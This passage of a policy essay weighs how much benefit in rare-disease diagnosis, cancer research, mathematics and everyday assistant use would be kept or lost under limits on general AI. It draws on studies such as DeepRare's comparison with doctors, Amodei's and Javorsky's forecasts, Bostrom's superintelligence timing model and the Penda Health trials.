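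The second stage uses DNA from large groups of people, such as the half a million volunteers in UK Biobank. If living adults often carry changes that look damaging in protein A but almost never in protein B, people evidently need B more. popEVE learns this relationship for each protein and adjusts the scores, so that a geneticist can rank all of a patient's variants in one list, worst first. It records only whether anyone carries a variant, not how many people do. This should make it fairer to people whose ancestors are poorly represented in the data, and a separate analysis that Orenbuch and colleagues cite found little bias towards Europeans in popEVE and significant bias in AlphaMissense.

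Researchers tested popEVE on about 31,000 children with severe developmental disorders. A looser threshold catches more sick children but also flags more healthy people. When popEVE's threshold is loose enough to catch half of the diagnosed children, it also flags a variant in 11 per cent of people in UK Biobank. AlphaMissense flags 44 per cent when it catches the same share of children. A doctor therefore has much more reason to take a warning from popEVE seriously than one from AlphaMissense.

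popEVE also pointed to 123 genes that nobody had previously linked to these disorders. They are only candidates, and other laboratories have to check each one. Global Genes' *New Artificial Intelligence Model Could Speed Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2025) mentions later studies of 25 of them. The program can pick out likely causes from the child's DNA alone, too, whereas geneticists usually want both parents' DNA for comparison. That matters to a child whose father is dead or absent, or whose hospital can afford only one test.

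A single narrow tool can help a child who is the only known patient with a disease, which is a good answer to the fixed-cost argument. But this tool works only for missense variants, and only if someone has sequenced the child's DNA. More than a quarter of the diseases in Orphanet are not genetic.

### Old drugs for untreated diseases

TxGNN searches for existing drugs that might work against diseases that have no treatment. These drugs have already gone through safety testing, so researchers can skip several years of work.

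TxGNN starts from a map that links 17,080 diseases to genes, symptoms and drugs. *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing* explains that a neural network uses this map to give every drug and disease a position in an abstract space, so that diseases with similar biology are close together. If an untreated disease is near one that has a treatment, TxGNN applies some of what it has learned about the treatable disease to the untreated one. It then ranks the drugs and shows the chain of links behind each suggestion, so that a doctor can judge whether it makes sense.

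To test TxGNN, its developers hid the known treatments for some diseases and had it predict them. They report that it was about 49 per cent more accurate than competing methods at picking suitable drugs. This shows that TxGNN can rediscover known treatments, but many rare diseases may have none among existing drugs. BenevolentAI used a similar map to choose the target for its failed eczema treatment. Even a correct suggestion needs a trial, and a company has little reason to pay for one if the drug's patent has expired and anyone can sell it.

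### DeepRare against five doctors

DeepRare, which Zhao and colleagues built in Shanghai, is a general language model that uses more than 40 specialist tools and sources. A doctor can give it ordinary notes, a list of symptoms or a file of the patient's gene variants. It turns the notes into standard medical terms, then searches for research papers and similar past cases. If the doctor has supplied gene variants, a specialist program ranks them. The language model lists possible diseases, looks up each one again to check whether it fits the patient, and starts over if none does. The doctor gets a ranked list of possible diseases with references.

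In the test that drew the most attention, DeepRare and five doctors worked on the same 163 cases from Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai. Each doctor had at least ten years' experience with rare diseases and could use search engines but no AI. DeepRare's first choice was right in 64.4 per cent of cases, compared with an average of 54.6 per cent for the doctors. The right disease was among DeepRare's top five in 78.5 per cent of cases and among the doctors' in 65.6 per cent, although the doctors could list fewer than five if they felt confident.

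The comparison favored the AI in one respect, because both sides saw only a list of symptoms from the patient's notes, while an experienced doctor normally examines the patient, asks questions and orders tests. Zhao and colleagues had also dropped 37 of the original 200 cases because the doctors thought the notes contained too little information. The result is still impressive, because specialists of this kind are scarce and most patients take years to reach one.

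DeepRare's searches, tools and repeated checks roughly doubled the score of the language model running it. Across five public datasets, OpenAI's GPT-4o put the right disease first in 26 per cent of cases on its own and in 55 per cent when it ran the full system. The results were nearly the same with other language models. GPT-4o is now old, and a current model would probably depend less on these additions.

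The specialist tools also did worse without a language model. DeepRare includes Exomiser, which ranks diseases using symptoms and genes. Zhao and colleagues also ran Exomiser alone on patients from two Chinese hospitals.

| Share of patients whose disease came first | Xinhua Hospital (168 patients) | Hunan Children's Hospital (162 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepRare, symptoms only | 39.9% | 33.3% |
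| Exomiser, symptoms and genes | 55.9% | 58.0% |
| DeepRare, symptoms and genes | 69.1% | 63.6% |

A gene test and a narrow tool together helped these patients more than a general system without the gene test. Adding the general system to the narrow tool gave a correct first answer for about 31 more of the 330 patients. Some of that gain comes from searching for papers and past cases, which a determined doctor could do by hand.

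The general model's advantage is clearer where cases are scarcest. Among diseases with ten or fewer cases in Zhao and colleagues' test data, DeepRare was right more than 80 per cent of the time for 31.8 per cent of diseases. DeepSeek-V3, the general model it normally runs on, reached that level for 23.5 per cent without any tools, and Baichuan-M1, a smaller language model specialised in medicine, did so for only 2.5 per cent. Part of that gap must be due to size, but a model trained on a very wide range of text may also have been trained on the one case report that matters. DeepRare can also look up diseases described as recently as last month, and researchers identify 260 to 280 new rare genetic diseases a year.

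Specialists reviewed 200 of DeepRare's failures, and in 38.5 per cent of them it had confused the disease with another that has almost the same symptoms. Only a laboratory test can separate such pairs, so searching more literature would not fix these errors. DeepRare also sometimes invented web addresses for its references. BMJ's *Reasoning Based AI in Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026) welcomed the system but noted that its clinical impact remains unproven. The natural next step would be a trial of whether patients get a correct diagnosis sooner.

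### A one-person drug company

Drugs have fixed costs as well, and a company has to pay most of them whether the drug is for 2,000 patients or 20 million. Some companies develop drugs for rare diseases anyway. In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration approved BBP-418, the first treatment for any form of limb-girdle muscular dystrophy, a group of inherited diseases that waste the muscles around the hips and shoulders. *FDA Approves BBP-418 as First Treatment for Limb-Girdle Muscular Dystrophy Type 2I/R9* (Ciccone, 2026) reports that patients' walking and breathing improved in a phase 3 trial.

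Anthropic hopes that general AI can make such projects much cheaper. Its *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) announced that the company had started its own drug programmes, including some for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy. They came with its purchase of Mithril Medicine, Cody Tranbarger's one-man biotech company. According to 龙's *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药！收购“一人药企”，联手6大巨头，最新研发进度曝光*, Tranbarger worked on two of these diseases and used Claude to handle contracts, deliveries and experiments with 11 outside laboratories. In under 18 months, he took a possible treatment for one of the diseases from an idea to tests in mice, with positive early results. If all goes well, it could be ready for human trials at the end of 2028.

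The mouse results are weak evidence that the treatment works. Mice with muscular dystrophy often respond to drugs that later disappoint in children, and the candidate is years behind BBP-418. The story is also weak evidence about Claude, because it is a single case with no comparison, told by the company that sells Claude. Outside laboratories did the experiments, and Tranbarger presumably made the main scientific decisions. Claude seems to have done mostly office work, which no specialist biology tool does. A one-person company can't hire managers for contracts, logistics and projects when a treatment for the disease may never earn the money back.

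At Enveda, a drug company and another Anthropic partner, manufacturing chemists had been spending up to 75 per cent of their time on documents. In a test on 1,061 pages, Claude found all 11 problems that human reviewers had found and seven they had missed, and the time people spent on the review fell from more than 25 hours to under three. These are the partners' own figures. Trials cost far more than paperwork, and Claude cannot find more patients for a trial when only 200 people have the disease.

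### Too few for a dataset or a market

Diagnosis and treatment of rare diseases both get the grade "partly preserved". Narrow tools do more than the fixed-cost argument implies, because popEVE and TxGNN cover thousands of diseases at once and do not need many patients with any one of them. Under a narrow-only rule, a child with a harmful missense variant and access to a sequencing laboratory would keep most of the benefit. Hospitals could keep Exomiser but would lose DeepRare, and with it a correct first answer for perhaps one in eleven patients whose genes have been sequenced. Patients with no gene test would lose more, because a language model's interpretation of their symptoms is the main help available to them. Most of these patients live in poorer countries or far from a specialist centre.

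A capability cap set above today's models would preserve nearly all of these benefits. DeepRare runs on a model well behind the current ones, and the Shanghai hospital ran it on local computers so that patients' data never left the building.

The people who depend most on general-purpose AI are those whose disease has too few patients to supply a dataset or a market for a drug. They are a small part of the hundreds of millions of people with a rare disease. In South Africa, about 0.4 per cent of rare-disease patients have a disease that affects no more than one person in a million, and the same share worldwide would be between 1 and 2 million people. That is probably too low, because the estimate rests on published cases and leaves out everyone who was never diagnosed. Many others have a less rare disease that no doctor has yet suspected, and some of them now describe their symptoms to a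 chatbot. DeepRare is of little use to them so far, because its developers designed it mainly for patients who already know that their illness is probably rare.

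## Curing cancer, and the people who cannot wait

In the cases so far, people would mostly lose help that general systems already give, such as reading papers or running specialist tools. The larger promised benefits depend on systems that nobody has built yet. Leaders of AI companies often say that AI will help cure cancer, which kills almost 10 million people a year. If they are right, millions of people could die because general AI was held back. A capability cap would not prevent these deaths, because it would forbid the systems that are supposed to find the cures.

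### The virtual biologist

The most detailed argument for this promise is *Machines of Loving Grace* by Amodei (2024), the head of Anthropic, who used to work in biology. Amodei imagines an AI that is smarter than Nobel prizewinners in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks, with millions of copies running at once, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought such a system could exist as early as 2026, and his forecast covers the five to ten years after it arrives.

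Amodei describes a "virtual biologist" that would do the whole job. It would choose the question, design the experiment, tell people or laboratory robots how to run it, and invent better ways of measuring the result. He says that sceptics instead picture a program that analyses whatever data biologists give it.

He estimates that roughly one major discovery a year accounts for more than half of all progress in biology, and that most of these discoveries are tools, such as gene editing, genome sequencing and mRNA vaccines. He thinks more talented researchers could make them at least ten times as fast. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests skill more than luck. Many also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Most of these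 discoveries don't depend on one another, so many copies of an AI could work on different ones at the same time.

A tenfold speedup would give 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. Amodei is very sceptical that 100 years of progress could happen in one year, because some experiments have to follow others and each takes time.

He thinks AI could cut both cancer deaths and new cases by 95 per cent or more. He notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2 per cent a year for decades. At that pace they would fall by 64 per cent in 50 years and 87 per cent in 100, and a 95 per cent fall would take almost 150. So unless AI also beat the trend, a compressed century would still leave about an eighth of today's death rate, though even that reduction would be an enormous achievement.

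Amodei acknowledges several things that could slow this down: cells and animals grow at their own speed, good data is scarce, living things are very complex, and laws and habits change slowly. He compares biology with particle physics, where brilliant people have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them. He also admits that he didn't use a rigorous method to draw up his list of cures. His main evidence that AI can solve a hard problem in biology is AlphaFold, which he acknowledges is a narrow tool.

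Amodei thinks clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so he expects trials to be less of an obstacle than most people do. Trials of more effective drugs do need fewer patients. Suppose half of patients survive on the existing treatment. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 55 per cent, researchers need about 1,600 patients in each group. If the new drug raised survival to 90 per cent, they would need only about 20 in each group. Regulators also move faster when a drug clearly works, and they approved the first mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months. Amodei thinks about a year from start to finish is realistic for a very good drug.

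But even a small trial that measures five-year survival takes five years. The COVID-19 trials could finish quickly because so many people were catching the virus. Amodei is especially hopeful about drugs that would stop a cancer at its earliest stage, and those may be the slowest to test, since researchers would have to follow people for years to see who fell ill.

### Measurements, patients and money

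Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, replies in *AI vs Cancer* (March 2026) that a shortage of intelligence is not the main obstacle to a cure. She has a side in this argument too, since Aguirre co-founded the nonprofit she works for. In an interview with the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit critical of the technology industry, she said that she lost her father to cancer more than ten years ago, and that when she went back to the medical literature, the survival rate had barely changed. This is compatible with the 2 per cent annual fall in death rates, which is an average across all cancers. Outcomes have improved a great deal for some and hardly at all for others.

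Javorsky says narrow tools do well where good data exists, as with mammograms. They can also predict whether a drug will be toxic, because chemists have long lists of compounds that did or did not harm people. She says small companies and universities build most of these tools. Nobody has collected data this good for much of the rest of cancer research. Electronic health records, for example, exist mainly to help hospitals send bills.

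Javorsky argues that biologists can't make up for poor data by calculating from known laws, as physicists sometimes can, because biology has no simple set of rules from which the rest follows. In principle a body obeys the laws of physics, but she says that even graphics chips covering the whole Earth couldn't simulate one for a week. Researchers therefore have to measure what happens. Cancer is especially hard to measure because it involves the immune system and the blood supply, changes over time, and can behave differently in two parts of the same tumour.

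This objection is good against an AI that only thinks, but weaker against the virtual biologist, whose job includes running experiments and inventing instruments. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* considers this reply. It accepts that superhuman AI could improve every researcher's work and help them choose better experiments, but denies that it could simulate a disease without the measurements. Both sides agree that researchers need new measurements, but disagree about how fast AI could get them. An AI might design a better microscope in an afternoon, but a laboratory would still have to build it, and researchers would still have to wait for tumours to grow in mice.

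Javorsky also argues that the world has already tried adding intelligence. By some estimates, medical knowledge took 50 years to double in the 1950s and now takes 73 days, yet the number of new treatments has stayed roughly flat. There are already more scientists than laboratory benches for them. The faster doubling is weak evidence against Amodei, because more papers don't necessarily bring more good ideas, and he wants to add rare talent. The shortage of benches is a bigger problem for him, because a million virtual biologists would have to wait for the same mice and equipment until somebody supplied more.

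Javorsky's budget comparison is striking, but it is a weaker argument. Companies are set to spend more than $540 billion on advanced AI and its infrastructure in 2026, about 75 times the $7.2 billion budget of America's National Cancer Institute. The comparison leaves out drug companies' research. It also isn't clear that investors would fund cancer laboratories if they could no longer build data centres. Javorsky is right, though, that new biotech companies could use the money, because their venture funding is at a ten-year low.

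In *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck* (2026), Ruxandra Teslo, who writes about the rules for testing medicines, puts most of the blame on trials and regulation. She estimates that trials take about seven years and cost more than a billion dollars per drug. She points to "Eroom's law", the observation that over several decades companies got fewer and fewer new drugs for each dollar of research, even as their scientific tools became far more powerful. The decline seems to have eased in the past decade. She attributes this partly to better use of genetics and partly to a shift towards cancer and rare diseases, where regulators often ask for less evidence.

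The companies and scientists in her examples already had the science. Adaptimmune brought two treatments for rare cancers to market and is struggling to survive because they cost so much to develop. Doctors saved a baby known as KJ with a gene-editing treatment made for that one child, but the team can't easily repeat it for the next child because manufacturing is so expensive, partly because of regulation. Teslo contrasts this with China, where she credits faster trials for much of the industry's rise. Chinese companies now account for more than half of large Western drug companies' licensing deals, up from none a decade ago.

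Vas Narasimhan of Novartis falls somewhere between the two camps. He forecasts that AI will cut development from twelve years to seven or eight, which would be a big improvement but is still far from one year. His forecast fits Teslo's figure fairly well. If trials take seven of the twelve years and don't get shorter, a drug would still take more than seven years even if AI cut the other five almost to nothing.

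Much of that saving doesn't need general AI, because narrow tools already shorten the search for a molecule. Under present trial rules, then, Teslo's argument makes a narrow-only rule look less harmful to patients. But if governments changed those rules to make trials much faster, the time spent finding and understanding treatments would matter more, and so would any advantage general AI has in that work. The Future of Life Institute's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer* reports that Javorsky also wants AI to help with trials and medical bureaucracy. Paperwork is among the jobs that general systems do best, so her programme might go better under a capability cap than under a narrow-only rule.

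### Proofs need no patients

Javorsky contrasts biology with mathematics, where people know the rules and more capable AI does bring faster progress. The past two years have shown that she was right about mathematics.

In July 2024 the best mathematical AI was narrow. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, reaching the standard of a silver medal. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and the programs took up to three days on some of them.

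In 2026 general systems settled problems that had defeated professional mathematicians for decades. The Decoder reported in May that an OpenAI model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. By July a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 claim about when certain algebraic functions can be reversed, in three or more dimensions. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that the proof appeared on the 18th and was formalised in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, the next day.

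That one day compares with the six years or so that rentosertib needs in human trials. A proof is finished once every step follows from the one before, so an AI can try an idea, have a computer check it and try another, thousands of times, without waiting for anything outside the data centre. Whether a cancer drug works depends on what happens inside patients, which researchers can learn only by giving them the drug and waiting.

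The mathematics also gives some support to Amodei. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify but very unlikely to turn up in a blind search. Someone who knew where to look could have found it at any time in the past eighty years. Amodei says much the same about CRISPR, and the counterexample makes it more believable that biologists could find other discoveries in what they already know. However, a biologist who noticed one would then need a laboratory to test it.

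These results also weaken the case for a narrow-only rule. General systems overtook the specialists in mathematics, even though developers can score a proof perfectly, which should make the field ideal for narrow tools. This may be because hard problems often need ideas from several fields, or because companies spent far more on the general models. Even AlphaProof learned from problems that a version of Gemini, Google's general model, had translated into Lean. The grade for mathematics is "partly preserved" because narrow provers would continue, but many of the hardest results would probably come later.

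Such proofs most benefit mathematicians and others who want to know the answers. Some theorems will eventually help engineers and programmers, and anyone can use a published theorem for free. Few people would be worse off if the unit distance problem had stayed open until 2040, but delay matters much more in medicine.

### Ten million lives, or two million

We can roughly estimate how much more by multiplying the number of people who die of cancer each year by the share of those deaths that the new treatments would prevent, and then by the number of years sooner that general AI would deliver the treatments. If cancer kills 10 million people a year, the treatments would prevent a fifth of those deaths, and general AI would deliver them five years sooner, then delay would lead to 10 million deaths. If trials limit the gain to one year, the figure is 2 million.

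These numbers are an illustration, not a forecast, and the answer changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Share of cancer deaths prevented | One year sooner | Five years sooner | Ten years sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 million | 2.5 million | 5 million |
| 20% | 2 million | 10 million | 20 million |
| 50% | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |

The benefit of general AI is what it adds to the narrow tools people would have anyway. Narasimhan hopes to save four or five years per drug, and Insilico says its narrow tools already save nearly three and a half. If both are right, general AI would save only about one more year, which supports the left-hand column. Amodei would object that his virtual biologist would find treatments that people would otherwise not discover for decades. In that case, even the right-hand column is too low. The left-hand column seems the safer guess for the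 next ten years, but Amodei's forecast matters more after that.

Treating cancer therefore gets the grade "partly preserved", but with less confidence than the earlier grades. Patients would keep nearly everything that AI does for them today, but under either policy they would lose an unknown share of the benefits Amodei expects.

People who are already old or ill would bear most of this loss. A healthy 25-year-old probably won't need a better cancer treatment in the next five years, but for someone whose cancer has spread, a treatment delayed that long will usually come too late to help. Javorsky makes the same point against the AI companies, arguing that people with cancer don't have time to wait for a future superintelligence either, and that money spent now on trials, measurements and specialist tools would help them sooner. She may be right about many of today's patients, who would probably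 die before Amodei's cures arrived even if nobody slowed AI down.

In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre promises that "almost everyone" would still benefit after a wait, but that depends on how long the wait is, and he doesn't give a number of years. About 170,000 people die every day from all causes, or 62 million a year, out of a little over 8 billion. A five-year wait would exclude roughly 4 per cent of the people now alive, so "almost everyone" would be a fair description of the rest. A 20-year wait would exclude about 15 per cent, more than a billion people. If future generations count too, almost everyone would benefit however long the wait, but the people who died during it would still miss out.

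His argument also depends on how dangerous it is to go faster. Ten million is about one in 800 of the people alive today. If rushing adds more than a one in 800 chance of killing everyone, and a five-year wait would remove that chance, then on average waiting saves more lives than it loses. Many people who worry about AI think the chance is far higher.

### Bostrom's operation

Bostrom (2026), one of the philosophers who first drew attention to that danger, reaches a very different result in a calculation published in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to risky surgery on a patient who will die without it. He considers only people now alive.

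His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 more years to live on average without it. If it goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year, which works out at around 1,400 more years of life. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With x as the chance of that, launching gives people more expected years of life when

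(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97 per cent. More generally, launching is better when

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after.

The earlier sum gives a limit of one in 800 and Bostrom gives 97 per cent, almost entirely because they assume different benefits. The sum is based on a few years' delay in treating one disease, while Bostrom considers the near-abolition of ageing and assumes that the alternative is never to have it. His limit falls to 33 per cent if superintelligence adds only 20 years to the average life. If it adds two years, the same formula gives less than 5 per cent.

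Few people propose never building superintelligence, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while researchers make it safer. This table shows some of his results. The left-hand column shows how much of the remaining risk researchers remove each year.

| Yearly cut in the risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 14.3 years |
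| 10% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 13.8 years |
| 50% | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years |

In the middle row, if launching has a 50 per cent risk of killing everyone, waiting a year cuts that risk by five percentage points. About one person in 40 dies during that year, which takes 1.25 points off the 50 per cent chance of living to benefit, so waiting is clearly worthwhile. As the risk shrinks, each further year removes less of it. At about 19 per cent, the reduction no longer outweighs the loss from deaths, and launching becomes the better choice in Bostrom's model.

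The waiting times depend on his other assumptions. If people value each future year 3 per cent less than the one before, the best wait in the top row at a risk of 50 per cent rises from zero to 29 years. A better quality of life after the launch shortens the waits, and a dislike of gambling lengthens them. In a later version, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study. He then tends to favour building the system quickly and pausing for a few months or years before releasing it, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A cap like Aguirre's would stop development before the system was finished.

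Bostrom also points out that people who are old, ill, poor or miserable should generally want an earlier launch date than others. In his model, if the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, someone with eight years left to live would want to launch immediately, while someone with 60 years left would want to wait nearly 13 years. If governments gave extra weight to the worst off, as some theories of justice recommend, they would launch sooner than the average person would choose.

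### Asking the patients

The mathematician Olle Häggström, who credits Bostrom as a major influence on his views about AI, found the paper alarming. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that it leaves out future generations, whom many living people care about. He thinks most people would find an offer of a 1,000-year life absurd if it came with even a 1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe in 2030. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent, but Häggström thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence, just as a surgeon asks the patient before operating.

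On the forum LessWrong, Jan Kulveit made a similar complaint about *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. People want their children to have good lives and don't want the world to end, and a count of healthy years leaves most of this out. Bostrom does allow for love of children and grandchildren, but argues that people's love for their parents and grandparents roughly cancels it. That seems too quick, because a grandmother who would gain from an early launch may still refuse to risk her grandchildren's lives for it, and the grandchildren may not want her to take that risk.

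Another reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have risked everything on a slim hope of immortality, and humanity might not have survived. Bostrom answered that he claims only that this moral view deserves some weight, not that it is the right one. He added that governments in practice care much more about living citizens than about people in the distant future. He also writes that his models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

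Kulveit expected people to quote the paper as a general argument for speed anyway. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, came close to this in issue 445 of his newsletter, *Import AI* (Clark, 2026). He introduced the paper under a heading that says superintelligence could save and extend lives, "so we should go for it".

The most important objection for narrow tools is that the main tables in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* assume people will go on dying at today's rate without superintelligence. He does consider medicine improving by other means, including specialised AI. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90 per cent within five years, he thinks it might make sense to put off superintelligence for 50 years, because most people alive today could expect to live that long. But as one reader complained, he never estimates how likely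 such a breakthrough is. Bostrom replied that progress against ageing has been slow so far, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, and he agreed that better longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer. Each death that narrow tools prevent makes it a little easier to wait for superintelligence's other benefits, but not for people whose illness the tools can't yet treat.

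## Everyday help from general assistants

More than a billion people already use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), often for small things such as a recipe or a clearer email. A general assistant is useful partly because people can ask it anything, so a rule allowing only narrow tools would probably take away more of the benefit here than in medicine or weather forecasting. How much more depends on whether assistants help people and how well separate tools could replace them.

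### What people ask for

Most accounts of everyday use start with *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and a Harvard economist that sorted 1.58 million messages by topic. *What ChatGPT Users Want* puts the main shares at 28.3 per cent for practical guidance, 28.1 per cent for writing and 21.3 per cent for finding information. People aged 18 to 25 sent 46 per cent of the messages. About one message in ten involved tutoring, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched* reports that work and personal use were roughly equal in June 2024, but that a year later 73 per cent of conversations were unrelated to work.

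Since then, the share of messages sent by people over 35 has risen in nearly every country, and in France and Czechia it rose by more than ten percentage points in a year. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) estimates that people with typically female names now account for most use, and that more than half of active users mainly write in a language other than English.

The same data suggests that people value breadth. OpenAI sorts requests into 53 kinds, and six months after signing up, users had tried twice as many as in their first four weeks. The doubling is less impressive than it sounds, because the count includes every kind a user has ever tried and so can't fall. Still, it shows that many people don't settle on one use.

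Other companies' assistants have a different mix of uses. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) estimates that 82 to 89 per cent of use of Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, which comes with Microsoft's office software, is for work. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that personal use of the company's assistant, Claude, grew from 35 to 42 per cent of conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, while coursework fell from 19 to 12 per cent, partly because of school holidays. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found that requests for recipes peak at about 6 p.m. and requests for advice on sleep at about 5 a.m. In personal conversations, people most often get an explanation (25 per cent) or a recommendation (22 per cent).

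Company figures like these are totals that outsiders can't break down. In a separate study with the same main title, *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) avoided this problem by paying 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their ChatGPT histories, with names and contact details removed. The histories contain 202,590 conversations. In each country, between 55 and 64 per cent were personal, and the rest were split about evenly between work and coursework. In India, coursework made up 26 per cent of women's conversations and 18 per cent of men's.

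Health was the most common topic in India and Brazil, and translation between Urdu and English was the most common in Pakistan. But each made up less than a tenth of a country's conversations, and covering nearly all the conversations took between 36 and 53 topics per country. The volunteers came from a website for paid online tasks, so they are probably more at ease with computers than most people in their countries. Even so, a government would evidently need many narrow tools to replace ChatGPT.

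### A second opinion in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where patients usually see a clinical officer instead of a doctor. Clinical officers have three years of medical training and an internship. As the officer types notes, a program called AI Consult sends them to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which returns a green, yellow or red signal. If the signal is red, the officer has to read the model's advice before going on, but still makes the decision. Penda wrote instructions for the model that include Kenyan guidelines and examples of good responses, but did not retrain it. Like Morgan Stanley's Debrief, AI Consult runs on a general model, so a rule that allowed only narrow AI would shut it down.

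*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool. Independent doctors who read the notes found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors in the group with AI, which means the tool avoided about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits. Most of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI. The doctors could judge only what the officers had written down, so a tool that prompts people to write fuller notes might look better on this measure than it is.

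Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested whether patients did better in a randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients in 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the other. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with AI, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. The raw and adjusted figures point in opposite directions, and 196 failures are too few to show whether the tool prevents a few failures per thousand patients or none.

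The trial did find improvements in recorded care. Officers with AI had about 1.7 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis, and also of recording an appropriate treatment plan. Experts rated about 92 per cent of a sample of red alerts as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and about 4 per cent as unsafe to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in only a fifth of these cases, which may have limited its effect. The model cost four cents per patient, while spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents.

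Michigan Public (2026) describes a child who would have gone home with an undetected heart problem if the tool had not flagged it. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. Such cases matter a great deal to the family but are too rare to show up in a trial this size. Agweyu and colleagues think measuring a modest effect on deaths and hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients.

Penda had also tried a much narrower tool. In 2019 it began adding decision trees to its records system to remind officers what to do for some common conditions. Within a year, adherence to guidelines rose from 40 per cent to over 90 per cent, though Penda was making other improvements at the same time. Korom and colleagues say the reminders still left gaps in history-taking and diagnosis, because they couldn't cover the range of problems that patients bring. Without a general model, patients with common illnesses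 may therefore keep much of the benefit, but the child with the heart problem probably would not.

### Judging symptoms at home

The evidence is less favorable for people who consult a chatbot without a clinician. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 adults in Britain written descriptions of medical problems and asked them to act as the patient. Participants chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either one of three general models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

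When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time and chose the right action 56.3 per cent of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2 per cent. They did no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and worse at naming conditions.

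In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, people left important details out of their first message. The models' replies still included a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but they also included wrong ones, and people often chose badly among them. In one case, two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One got advice from the model to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

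The control group had roughly the help that a narrow-only rule would leave people with, so on this evidence patients would lose nothing under such a rule. However, the models date from 2024, and the participants were not ill. A person with real chest pain may describe it more carefully than someone reading about it. Newer models may also ask better questions, but *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* tested 16 versions of ChatGPT on 45 written cases and found no overall improvement in the newer ones. The best version was right 78 per cent of the time.

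A symptom checker is a narrow tool for the same job. It asks a series of questions, which can collect details that a worried person might not think to mention, and then tells the user whether to see a doctor. In *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events*, one such program gave the right advice in 91 per cent of test cases based on real patients whom staff had originally sent to the wrong level of care. Brown (2025), in *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, compared GPT-5 and a Google model with the checker run by Britain's National Health Service, but used only ten invented cases, which can't show which is better. The general models recognised all five emergencies but sometimes recommended emergency care unnecessarily in the five milder cases. The checker got all the milder cases right but underrated one emergency.

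Quality also varies between checkers. Donner-Banzhoff, Schaefer and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Symptom checkers* that studies so far show limited accuracy and have designs that could easily bias the results. So there is little sign that a good checker would be worse than a chatbot for deciding whether to see a doctor. But the checker won't help with what comes next, such as understanding a new prescription or working out how to ask an employer for time off.

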